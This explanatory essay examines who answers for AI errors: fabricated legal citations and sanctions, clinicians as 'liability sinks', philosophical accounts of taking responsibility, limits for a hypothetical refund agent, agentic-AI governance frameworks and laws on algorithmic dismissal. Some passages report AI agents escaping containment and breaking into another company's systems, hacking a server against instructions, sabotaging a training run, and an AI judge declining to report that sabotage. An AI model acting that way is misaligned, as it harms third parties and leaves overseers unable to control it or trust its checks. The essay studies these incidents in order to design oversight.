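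In April a judge ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Two more senior judges then considered whether to go further. The pupil denied using AI for her research, though she later suggested she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence. Proceedings against her alone also would not have covered the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. They referred her to her regulator and asked it to look into her supervision, which her chambers said had been adequate. They also referred the solicitor to his regulator.

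They cleared the paralegal completely. The judge in April had known only that the letter came from her. Her internal emails, available after the client waived confidentiality, showed that she had passed every question to the pupil or her supervisor and done as he told her.

Checking that the five cases existed would have taken a few minutes on a free government website. Such a quick check makes it easy to require a lawyer's signature, but a lawyer must also check what each case says. The judges in *Ayinde* also ruled on an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the other 27 cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. Looking up all 45 citations at two minutes each would have taken an hour and a half, and reading the 27 real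 cases at 20 minutes each would have taken another nine hours.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer who checked only whether each case existed would miss almost half of the errors. Misdescribed cases take the most work to find because, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, the case is real and may concern a related area of law. Specialised tools do not remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, although those tools have probably improved since.

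### Whether sanctions make lawyers check

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began to collect decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. He had found 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and that he does not track fake citations more broadly.

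The total includes people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. When Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October, such people accounted for 885 of 1,492. Lawyers accounted for 587, and the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of those. Some entries are only warnings. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many fabrications went unnoticed.

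In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The count was 462 cases in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and it stood at 117 for the unfinished fourth quarter when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. The most recent figures are the least certain, because decisions come some time after the filings and he may find more later.

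Better tools may also produce errors that are harder to notice. Calvert (2026) warns in *A Ceaseless Struggle* of false quotations and claims that look genuine. If judges miss those more often than invented cases, the count of detected errors could fall faster than the actual number.

American courts had been punishing lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and the number of cases rose for more than two years. Judge Anna Manasco drew a conclusion from this in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit over Alabama's prisons. In May 2025, Butler Snow lawyers defending a former prisons commissioner filed two motions with five citations that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had added the citations without checking them, and two others whose names were on the motions had not checked them either. The prisoner's lawyers noticed that the citations were false.

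The firm could not claim that it lacked money or didn't know the risks. *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) reports that it had received more than $40 million from the state since 2020 and had a committee on AI. Its written policy from June 2023 required approval and independent verification, according to the case tracker Legal AI Governance. Manasco called the lawyers' conduct "recklessness in the extreme", according to the Associated Press' *Judge sanctions lawyers for using fake AI citations in Ala. prison case*. She decided that a fine would not be enough, so she removed all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly, referred them to the bodies that license them, and made them show her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other cases.

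Rough arithmetic supports her view of fines. Suppose that checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, that an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invention, and that courts notice half of these. Vaquill AI found payments in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If every payment were $3,000, a lawyer who skipped the check would lose about $40 on average, far less than the value of the hour. But if a professional sanction cost the lawyer $150,000 in lost work, and courts imposed one as often as the database records, the average loss would rise by almost $1,500. On these numbers, only the risk to the lawyer's career makes the check worth an hour.

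However, few lawyers can have made that calculation and decided to take the risk. Many presumably believed that the citations were real, and a threat has little effect on someone who does not think she is taking a risk. The High Court judges said that professional bodies had issued plenty of guidance but that this alone was "insufficient". In future, they said, they would ask whether the heads of firms and chambers had taken practical steps. Manasco, by contrast, did not sanction Butler Snow, partly because the firm already had a policy. A bank could learn the wrong lesson from that and write a policy that officers must read every file, give them three minutes for each, and point to the policy when something goes wrong.

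The fall in 2026 does not prove that harsher sanctions work, since Charlotin's explanation would produce the same result. Someone could test this by comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves. Better tools should help both groups, but only lawyers risk losing a licence, so a steeper fall among lawyers would suggest that sanctions contributed.

Sanctions may be better at making lawyers answer for mistakes than at preventing them. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief containing several invented citations and for her evasive answers when the court asked about them. The court added that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A lawyer who follows that advice tells the court what she did and how the error got in.

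### Signing for a diagnosis

Some medical AI outputs are as easy to check as a citation. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a standard reference, or correct a draft note of a conversation she took part in. But a radiologist cannot look up whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. To check an AI system's answer, she has to read the scan herself, and if she disagrees, it may take months to find out which reading was right.

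Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing legal liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. In the usual design, an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or rejects it. Lawton and colleagues argue that this can reduce the clinician's role to quickly checking the machine's output, while leaving her legally accountable for the decision even though she neither understands nor controls how the system reached its recommendation. She also has less opportunity to find out what matters to the patient and decide with him, which is what she does best, and they would prefer designs that leave her that role.

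The risk to a professional who signs off a machine's decision depends on who pays if it is wrong. In English hospitals the employer normally pays compensation for a doctor's negligence, so a doctor there has less to fear from being sued than from an investigation by her regulator. If a doctor chose to use the system, knew roughly how often it was wrong and had time to examine the patient, it is hard to see why she should be less responsible for her decision than if she had relied on a blood test. Holding her responsible is harder to justify when her hospital chose the system and gave her too many patients to check its results.

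Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagrees with an AI, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In the experiment, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and whose patient was suing. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI had also found nothing, or that it had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

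| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing with an AI that turned out to be wrong hardly protected the radiologist, and the small differences from the first row could be chance. Participants were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI made mistakes, though this effect was clearer for the bleed than for the cancer. The direction of the effect is more believable than the percentages, which are a poor guide to verdicts because participants were individuals reading a short description, while a real jury would hear experts and argue about the case.

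A jury also sees an unrepresentative sample of a radiologist's disagreements with an AI system. Suppose the system marks 100 scans as suspicious and half of the alarms are false. The radiologist dismisses 50 alarms, of which 45 are false and five are real. She was right nine times in ten, but only the five patients she was wrong about have a reason to sue, and each of their juries will hear that the system had found the disease. If she protects herself by never dismissing an alarm, those five patients get treatment and another 45 have tests they did not need. That might be worthwhile if the disease is dangerous and the test is inexpensive, but her signature would no longer show that she had made her own judgment.

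In its 2024 guidance on AI, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, holds physicians responsible for how they use AI in a patient's care. It expects them to be able to explain why they followed or departed from a recommendation. They can do this even if nobody can explain how the system works, because they have to give only their own reasons. It is less clear whether "it is usually better at this than I am" counts as a reason. Dennett would have said that it does, so long as the system's record is good. A board that rejected this reason would be asking doctors who had relied on the system to pretend that they had reached the judgment themselves.

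### Sharing the responsibility

Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby proposed in 2023 that doctors should not have to bear this responsibility alone. They accept that medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect creates responsibility gaps, which do serious moral harm if everyone ignores them. They want the people with a stake in the system to voluntarily take on some moral responsibility, including for errors that are not strictly their fault. If they do, Lang and colleagues argue, it is permissible for hospitals to use such systems.

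Under this proposal, if a program wrongly diagnosed a patient with cancer, her doctor could explain why he trusted the result, the hospital why it bought the program, and the developer what data the program was trained on and what would now change. Each would be explaining something they had some control over. The patient would get a fuller account than a single doctor could give, and the doctor would no longer answer for choices he never made.

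The weakness is that the developer would accept responsibility only voluntarily. It knows the most about the program, but it can decline with little consequence because it never meets the patient, whereas the doctor sees her the next morning. National Magazine (2026) makes a similar complaint about law. It counts 138 Canadian decisions involving fictitious citations and objects that every response so far has targeted users, not the companies that make the tools. A hospital has some leverage, however. Lang and colleagues make use of the system conditional on others sharing responsibility, so a hospital that agreed with them could refuse to buy it until the developer promised in writing to answer patients' questions.

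A junior doctor has no such leverage. If a consultant tells her that everyone on the ward has agreed to share responsibility for the new program, she can hardly refuse. She would be volunteering in name only, and she might be taking on the share that the consultant wanted to be rid of.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the loan officer is 24 and in her first job, and her manager hands her a form stating that she accepts responsibility for every decision the scoring system makes at her branch. She cannot inspect the system and would probably lose her job if she refused. Several philosophers have argued that a person can take responsibility for a machine without being at fault, and each of them needs to explain why the form alone does not establish that she is responsible.

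Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agreed with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for each death in war, but in 2015 they suggested a way to make someone responsible that they thought he had overlooked. A person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" for an autonomous weapon by agreeing beforehand to be responsible for whatever it did, even with no other connection to it. In exchange for the prestige of high office, that person would accept the risk of having to answer for an unpredictable machine.

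The condition about standing excludes the young officer, who gets no prestige in return for accepting the blame. It also suggests a test of whether an exchange is fair. If the bank offered her £3,000 a year to sign, and the system had a 2% chance each year of causing a scandal that would cost her £400,000 in future earnings, she would be giving up £8,000 a year on average to gain £3,000. A director who received an extra £100,000 to run the whole lending business might reasonably accept a similar risk. But the idea of a blank check doesn't require the director to sign it. He decides who signs, and if he gives the form to the young officer, she may become a moral crumple zone, with her signature used as evidence against her.

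Signing may also not be able to do what Champagne and Tonkens want. If the director could not have known that the system would misjudge a flood, it is strange to think that he deserves blame for it because he once agreed to take the blame. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener asked whether someone can become responsible just by saying so, as a patient can make an operation permissible just by consenting to it. He rejected Champagne and Tonkens's version, in which the person takes on liability, and defended a weaker one, in which the person takes on a duty to answer for the harm. The weaker version is easier to believe, because people take on duties by saying so whenever they make a promise.

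The comparison with consent helps the young officer, because consent given under a threat does not count. If a patient agreed to surgery only because the surgeon threatened to take his house, his agreement would not make the operation permissible. Likewise, her signature might create no duty if she signed only to keep her job. But ordinary employment always involves some pressure. Most people would stop working if their employers stopped paying them, and their contracts are still valid. Kiener therefore needs to explain how much pressure is too much. A sensible first question is whether she could have refused this duty and kept the rest of her job.

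If she did freely take on the duty to answer, the bank would owe her the information to fulfil it.

### Owning what one builds

Computing professionals have a closer connection to the harm a system causes than a signature alone would give them. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that they must take responsibility for the systems they build even when they are not to blame for the results. He rejects solutions that assign responsibility from above. Strict liability can make someone pay, he says, but does not tell us how to judge that person morally. A professional code can ensure that someone is held to account, but we still need a reason why it should be the programmer. Enforcement in computing is also weak, because someone expelled from a professional association for breaking its code can go on working, whereas a doctor who loses her licence cannot.

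Goetze starts from ordinary cases in which people answer for conduct that is not their own. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect his parents to apologise, see whether the cousin is hurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded him, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what being a parent involves. Goetze calls the connection between the parents and their child's conduct moral entanglement. Such a connection exists where it is unclear how far one person's agency extends into the behaviour of another person, a group, an animal or a machine.

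He finds two such connections between programmers and their systems:

1. The system's behaviour carries their choices. Even if it learned from data, they picked the data, set what it would be rewarded for and decided when its training was finished.
2. Their role puts them in the best position to foresee harm and to correct it.

So when a system does harm, they should apologise, help the victim understand what happened, make amends where they can and change the system. In some cases they should stop working on systems of that kind. On this account, they can also take some credit when a system does good, as parents may be proud of a child. Under Kiener's later idea of strict answerability, they should do much the same, but for different reasons.

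This is the most natural description of what the baker might want from the software firm. Even if the developer who decided how to treat months without sales was careful, his own judgment may have contributed to the refusal. He could tell the baker so and change the rule.

Goetze's account is less reassuring about junior staff. A programmer is entangled whether or not she accepts it, so a manager who pressed her to accept it would only be reminding her of a duty she already had. Goetze adds that the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. A devoted young programmer who thinks of the system as her life's work could then owe more than a director who thinks of it as one investment among several. That seems the wrong way round, because the director had more influence over where the system was used and is better able to pay for the damage.

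Goetze can reply that entanglement extends beyond programmers. In his example of an autonomous drone that kills a child, it includes the officers who deployed the drone and the politicians who authorised it. He also accepts that a senior leader who insists on deploying an unreliable system, against the warnings of technical staff, may be a better candidate for responsibility than the staff are. These replies bring in the people above the junior programmer but leave open how much each should do. Everyone can easily apologise, but compensation and a change to the product need money and authority, so it would be reasonable to expect those mainly from the people who have them.

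### When a junior is told to sign

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a junior lawyer remains bound by her professional duties even when she acts on orders. She has a defence if she followed a supervisor's reasonable answer to a question on which lawyers could disagree. Whether a case exists is not such a question, so an order to cite an invented one would not excuse her. The supervisor would also be responsible for giving the order, or for doing nothing after learning of the false citation in time to correct it.

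The rule makes it riskier for the junior to obey and gives her a reason to refuse that her supervisor has to take seriously. It can also make a superior responsible for a subordinate's work. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case. The judge had issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and contained invented extracts from a law and declarations from fictitious people. A law clerk had drafted the order with AI, but the judge was still responsible for it. The judge called the errors clerical, but the appeals court was not persuaded, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

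None of this protects someone who cannot prove what she was told. The paralegal in *Ayinde* could prove it only because the client allowed the court to see her emails. For the same protection, the loan officer would need to have kept her manager's message telling her to spend three minutes on each file.

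## Workplace rules for who decides and who answers

The loan officer should not have to save her manager's messages to prove what he told her to do. Her bank could settle who decides what before anything goes wrong. For each decision it delegates to a machine, the bank would name one person to answer for that decision, write down what the machine may read, propose and carry out, and build those limits into the systems the machine uses. It would also need records, a rule for stopping the machine, and a way to appeal. Many organisations have probably not even named that person, since the business leaders in the Wharton survey disagreed about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes.

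### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen goods lets an AI agent handle refunds. On an ordinary day 75 customers ask for their money back. The agent reads each request, looks up the order and pays most of the claims itself. The shop's rules could fit on one page (the figures here are invented):

| Question | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Who answers for refunds? | The head of customer service, by name |
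| What may the agent read? | The order, the delivery record and the customer's messages, but no card numbers |
| What may it propose? | Any refund or refusal |
| What may it carry out alone? | One refund per order, up to £100, to the card the customer paid with |
| How much may it pay in a day? | £2,500 in total |
| Who approves exceptions? | A reviewer up to £500, and the head of customer service above that |
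| Who may suspend it? | Any reviewer, or the payments engineer on duty; only the head of customer service may restart it |
| What does the shop record? | The request, the evidence the agent used, the amount and the name of anyone who approved it |
| How can a customer appeal? | To a member of staff who did not make the first decision, with an answer in five working days |

A limit on each refund is weak protection by itself. Suppose a software update makes the agent misread delivery records, and it pays 200 refunds of £90. Each payment is below £100, so none needs approval, and the shop loses £18,000. At one refund every three seconds, this takes ten minutes, so staff might not notice in time to stop it. With the daily limit of £2,500, the agent can pay at most 27 of these refunds, or £2,430.

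The daily limit can miss small losses that add up. The agent normally pays 50 refunds a day, averaging £30 each, for a total of £1,500. If it also wrongly paid out £500 every day, it would never reach the limit, and after 90 days the shop would have lost £45,000. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the refunds that needed no approval.

The other 25 requests go to a reviewer. Ten are for more than £100, and 15 are claims that the agent would refuse. If each takes six minutes, these 25 take two and a half hours, and a reviewer can check 70 in a seven-hour shift.

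The agent's daily refund limit allows for a bad day, but not an extreme one. Suppose the shop has sold a faulty batch of £40 kettles, and 300 customers complain at once. The agent reaches its limit after 62 refunds, and the remaining 238 would take one reviewer more than three days. The head of customer service could raise the limit by £12,000 for refunds on that kettle that day, and record why. Telling the reviewer to finish all 238 in one shift would be a mistake, because it would leave less than two minutes for each.

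Spending limits protect the shop but don't help a customer with a good claim. An agent that cannot pay more than £100 could still refuse everyone, and its daily total would not show a problem. The shop therefore lets the agent propose refusals but not issue them. UnitedHealth describes a similar division of authority between its coordinators and physicians. Under this rule, the bank's scoring system could have approved loans alone, but it would have had to send the baker's refusal to an officer.

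### Limits the agent cannot talk its way past

A limit on the shop's agent is much more reliable if the payment system enforces it than if it is only written into the agent's instructions. In the invented case from Singapore, Alice's agent hacked into a server even though she had instructed it to ask first. The payment system can reject any refund that is too large or would take the day's total too high, whatever the agent has concluded. Likewise, an agent cannot leak card numbers if its login does not give it access to them.

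The daily limit should apply to the payments account rather than to each agent, because agents can pass work to other agents. If the refund agent started ten copies of itself and each had its own £2,500 limit, the shop could lose £25,000 in a day. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a permission scheme in which an agent can pass on a task with narrower access than its own. The refund agent could let a helper pay £40 on one order without giving it authority over other orders. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie each agent to a human owner and expire after a set time, or sooner if revoked. An investigator could then trace a payment to a person, but the credential could not show whether that person understood what the agent would do.

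Technical barriers can fail too. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts an incident from July 2026. During a security test at OpenAI, an agent escaped the environment meant to contain it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that did not hold. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, objects to saying the model went "rogue", because it was still pursuing its assigned task, under conditions people had chosen.

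A refund agent is far less dangerous, but the shop still needs someone to watch for signs that a limit has failed, and a way to switch the agent off that does not depend on the agent. It also needs an automatic stop, since no reviewer could keep up with a refund every three seconds. For example, the payment system could suspend the agent whenever it refunds three times the usual amount in an hour.

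DeBardeleben's main argument concerns deterrence. A clerk about to pay 200 dubious refunds would know she could lose her job, and this would affect what she did next. An agent has no job to lose, and the consequences fall later on the people and the company around it, so even strict liability cannot deter the agent at the moment it pays. DeBardeleben concludes that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. He also wants systems to refuse to act when their authority is unclear and to prefer actions that people can undo.

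Another AI system could handle some of the approvals, but a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Giving a checker different information can help more than just getting a second opinion. If the refund agent has misread a delivery record, a checker that sees only the agent's summary will probably agree with it, while one that gets the courier's own data might find the error.

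### What the published frameworks require

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) advises organisations that use agents to first assess how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how freely it chooses its own steps. They should then give the agent only the access it needs and have a procedure for taking it offline. The framework also recommends that staff be unable to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that the organisation record each delegation.

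IMDA also wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and its examples include payments. Read literally, that would send all 50 of the shop's routine refunds to the reviewer. But IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and elsewhere it describes setups where only payments above a set amount need approval. The shop's £100 limit would fit that description.

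The framework is less definite about who answers. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams protect them, and the staff who use them follow the policy and report problems. The illustration does not make one named person responsible for each kind of decision. IMDA suggests that an organisation may need to tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A customer who complained to a department could still face the problem of many hands, and tying an agent to a supervising agent leaves open who answers for the supervising agent.

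The framework is guidance, according to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In May 2026, IMDA added more advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update draws on comments from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google.

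Case studies like these can show that companies are able to follow the advice, but testing whether it reduces harm would require comparing organisations that follow it with similar ones that don't. For example, a retailer with 40 branches could introduce the limits and audits in 20 of them, chosen at random, and then compare the money lost and the complaints upheld in the two groups.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a more ambitious scheme for a hypothetical market in which agents hire other agents, and sometimes people. It describes delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, and proposes several rules for it.

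An agent with little record works under caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight, and it gets more freedom as its reputation improves. If its reputation suddenly falls, or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" cancels its permissions down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The shop should worry about this even if the inflation isn't deliberate, because 10,000 correct refunds of £10 are poor evidence of how its agent would handle a disputed £400 claim.

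They would also make delegation depend on whether someone can check the result. If a task is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the system should divide it into smaller parts until each can be verified. This partly works for refunds, since a courier's records can usually show whether a kettle arrived. It is harder to see how it would work for the baker, because however finely the bank divided his application, one part would still be a judgment about whether his customers would come back after the flood.

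Long chains of agents are also hard to oversee. The shop's agent might ask a courier's agent about a broken kettle, and the courier's agent might ask a third agent to examine a photograph. Nobody can expect the customer, or even the head of customer service, to audit the third agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Accepting liability means little unless a company that can pay for the damage backs the agent.

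The paper is a proposal meant to inform future technical standards, and DeBardeleben's paper is also conceptual, so neither is evidence that the rules reduce harm. Some of the rules hardly need testing. If the payment system works and cannot send more than £2,500 a day, the agent's refunds cannot cost the shop more than that in a day. Human approval does need testing, and the experiments on human review so far are discouraging.

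Both frameworks partly address this. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether approvals work. Tomašev and colleagues would require reviewers to give reasons in uncertain cases, but warn against asking them about everything, because people who get constant alarms start approving automatically. Neither framework specifies how many requests a day are too many, so the shop would have to find out by testing its own reviewers.

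### Owners without power, and other ways for rules to fail

A named owner can be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they don't control. Suppose the rules name the head of customer service, but the technology director sets the agent's limits and the chief executive has promised investors that it will handle 95% of refunds. The head of customer service can see that something is wrong but has no power to change it. A simple test is whether she could have lowered the limit or suspended the agent last week without anyone's permission, and whether she had the figures she needed to see that she should. If she could not, the shop should give her that power or name someone who has it. In some companies, only the chief executive does.

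Written rules can also take the place of judgment. Butler Snow had a policy on AI, but its lawyers still did not look up their citations. The shop could easily have perfect records in which a reviewer has ticked "evidence considered" 70 times a day. If the shop adds a box for what she checked, she may only write the same sentence 70 times. The shop would learn more by planting a few false claims and seeing whether she catches them.

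Rules about money can even keep people from noticing what matters. Suppose a customer asks for her £40 back because her kettle's handle came off and she scalded her hand. The claim is valid and below every limit, so the agent pays it in two seconds, and nobody at the shop learns that the kettle is dangerous. A clerk would probably have told someone. The list of exceptions therefore has to include other things besides large sums, such as any mention of an injury, and someone has to keep asking what else belongs on it.

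Reviewers who see only exceptions may also forget what an ordinary claim looks like. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that an agent could have done, to maintain their skills. For example, the shop's reviewer could handle five routine refunds a day, which would take half an hour.

Strict limits can also cost more than the errors they prevent. Suppose the shop lowers the limit for a single refund from £100 to £50, which sends the reviewer another eight claims a day, averaging £75. At £20 an hour, each six-minute check costs £2. If the agent would have wrongly paid 2% of these claims, each check saves an average of £1.50, even if the reviewer catches every error. The shop would spend £16 a day to save £12, and eight customers would wait longer for their money. The lower limit would save money only if the agent would have wrongly paid more than about 2.7% of these claims.

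Tomašev and colleagues accept this point, and would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip most of their safeguards. But the costs and benefits vary between limits. The daily limit costs nothing on most days. If it stopped the agent unnecessarily three times a year, and each stop used £100 of staff time, it would cost £300 a year. It would reduce the cost of the failure with the 200 refunds by £15,570, so it is worth having if such a failure has more than about a 2% chance of happening each year.

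### Dismissal by software

Suppose the shop uses software to judge its reviewers as well as its refunds. The program scores reviewers on claims checked per hour and recommends dismissing the slowest. One reviewer takes nine minutes per claim because she gets the difficult ones and reads the messages. She checks 46 in a shift while her colleagues check 70, so her score is the worst in the team.

Software that manages people is already common. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their company had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

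On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision.

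National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If a person checks the file and finds that they were on legally protected leave, the employer cannot discipline the employee based on the flag.

An employer that relied primarily on a system to make a decision must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the notice must confirm that a person corroborated the output and include a contact for the employee. The employee can also ask for a meaningful description of the data about them that the system used.

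The law has large exceptions. It does not cover spam filters, firewalls, calculators or databases. Its rules on human review apply only to discipline and dismissal, so an employer can still let software reject job applicants or decide promotions, subject to other laws. The law also leaves out independent contractors, including many people who work through apps. A broader bill would have covered all of these, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, Elletson (2025) quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". This is the same objection made to strict limits, and it has some force, because workers who were notified about every scheduling program would soon stop reading the notices.

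Employers may be able to avoid the remaining duties because the statute does not define "primarily relies". An employer could say that the score was one factor among several, and so deny that it owed the reviewer corroboration or a notice.

Corroboration can also be meaningless if the person uses only the data the system used. The shop's records will correctly confirm that the reviewer takes nine minutes per claim, but they may not show that she gets the hardest claims. Robodebt's averaged debts would have passed this kind of check too, since they matched the tax office's totals exactly. The law permits the person checking to look further, but whether they do will depend on their time and their employer.

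The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It bans dismissal by algorithm and makes platforms explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Workers also have a right to human review of significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, or collect data while they are not working or offering to work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025).

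Under the directive, the law also presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work. The platform must then disprove it. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) adds that automated monitoring and decision-making can count among those facts, whatever the contract says. A company that uses software to manage its couriers may therefore give them evidence that they are its employees.

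Workers depend on their own countries to write most of these rights into national law, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Lithuania had become the fourth of the 27 EU countries to do so by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by EUobserver. A few others, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, had some of the rules in place.

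The European Commission can take governments to court for implementing a directive late. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays over a directive on whistleblowers. Such fines will do little for a courier whose account an app closes this winter, although the general European right against solely automated decisions may already help him.

The two laws leave out different workers. SB 947 does not cover a courier who works as a contractor in Los Angeles, while the directive presumably does not cover an employee who checks refunds for a shop in Berlin. The directive applies only to platforms that organise people's work at a customer's request. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that this definition extends well beyond delivery and taxi apps, for example to sites for freelancers.

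Neither law has been in force long enough for anyone to know whether it prevents wrongful dismissals. Because some governments are late in putting their rules into effect, researchers could compare how often the same platform closes workers' accounts in Italy and in Germany, before and after each country's rules begin to apply. Someone independent should also re-examine a sample of the closures that human reviewers upheld.
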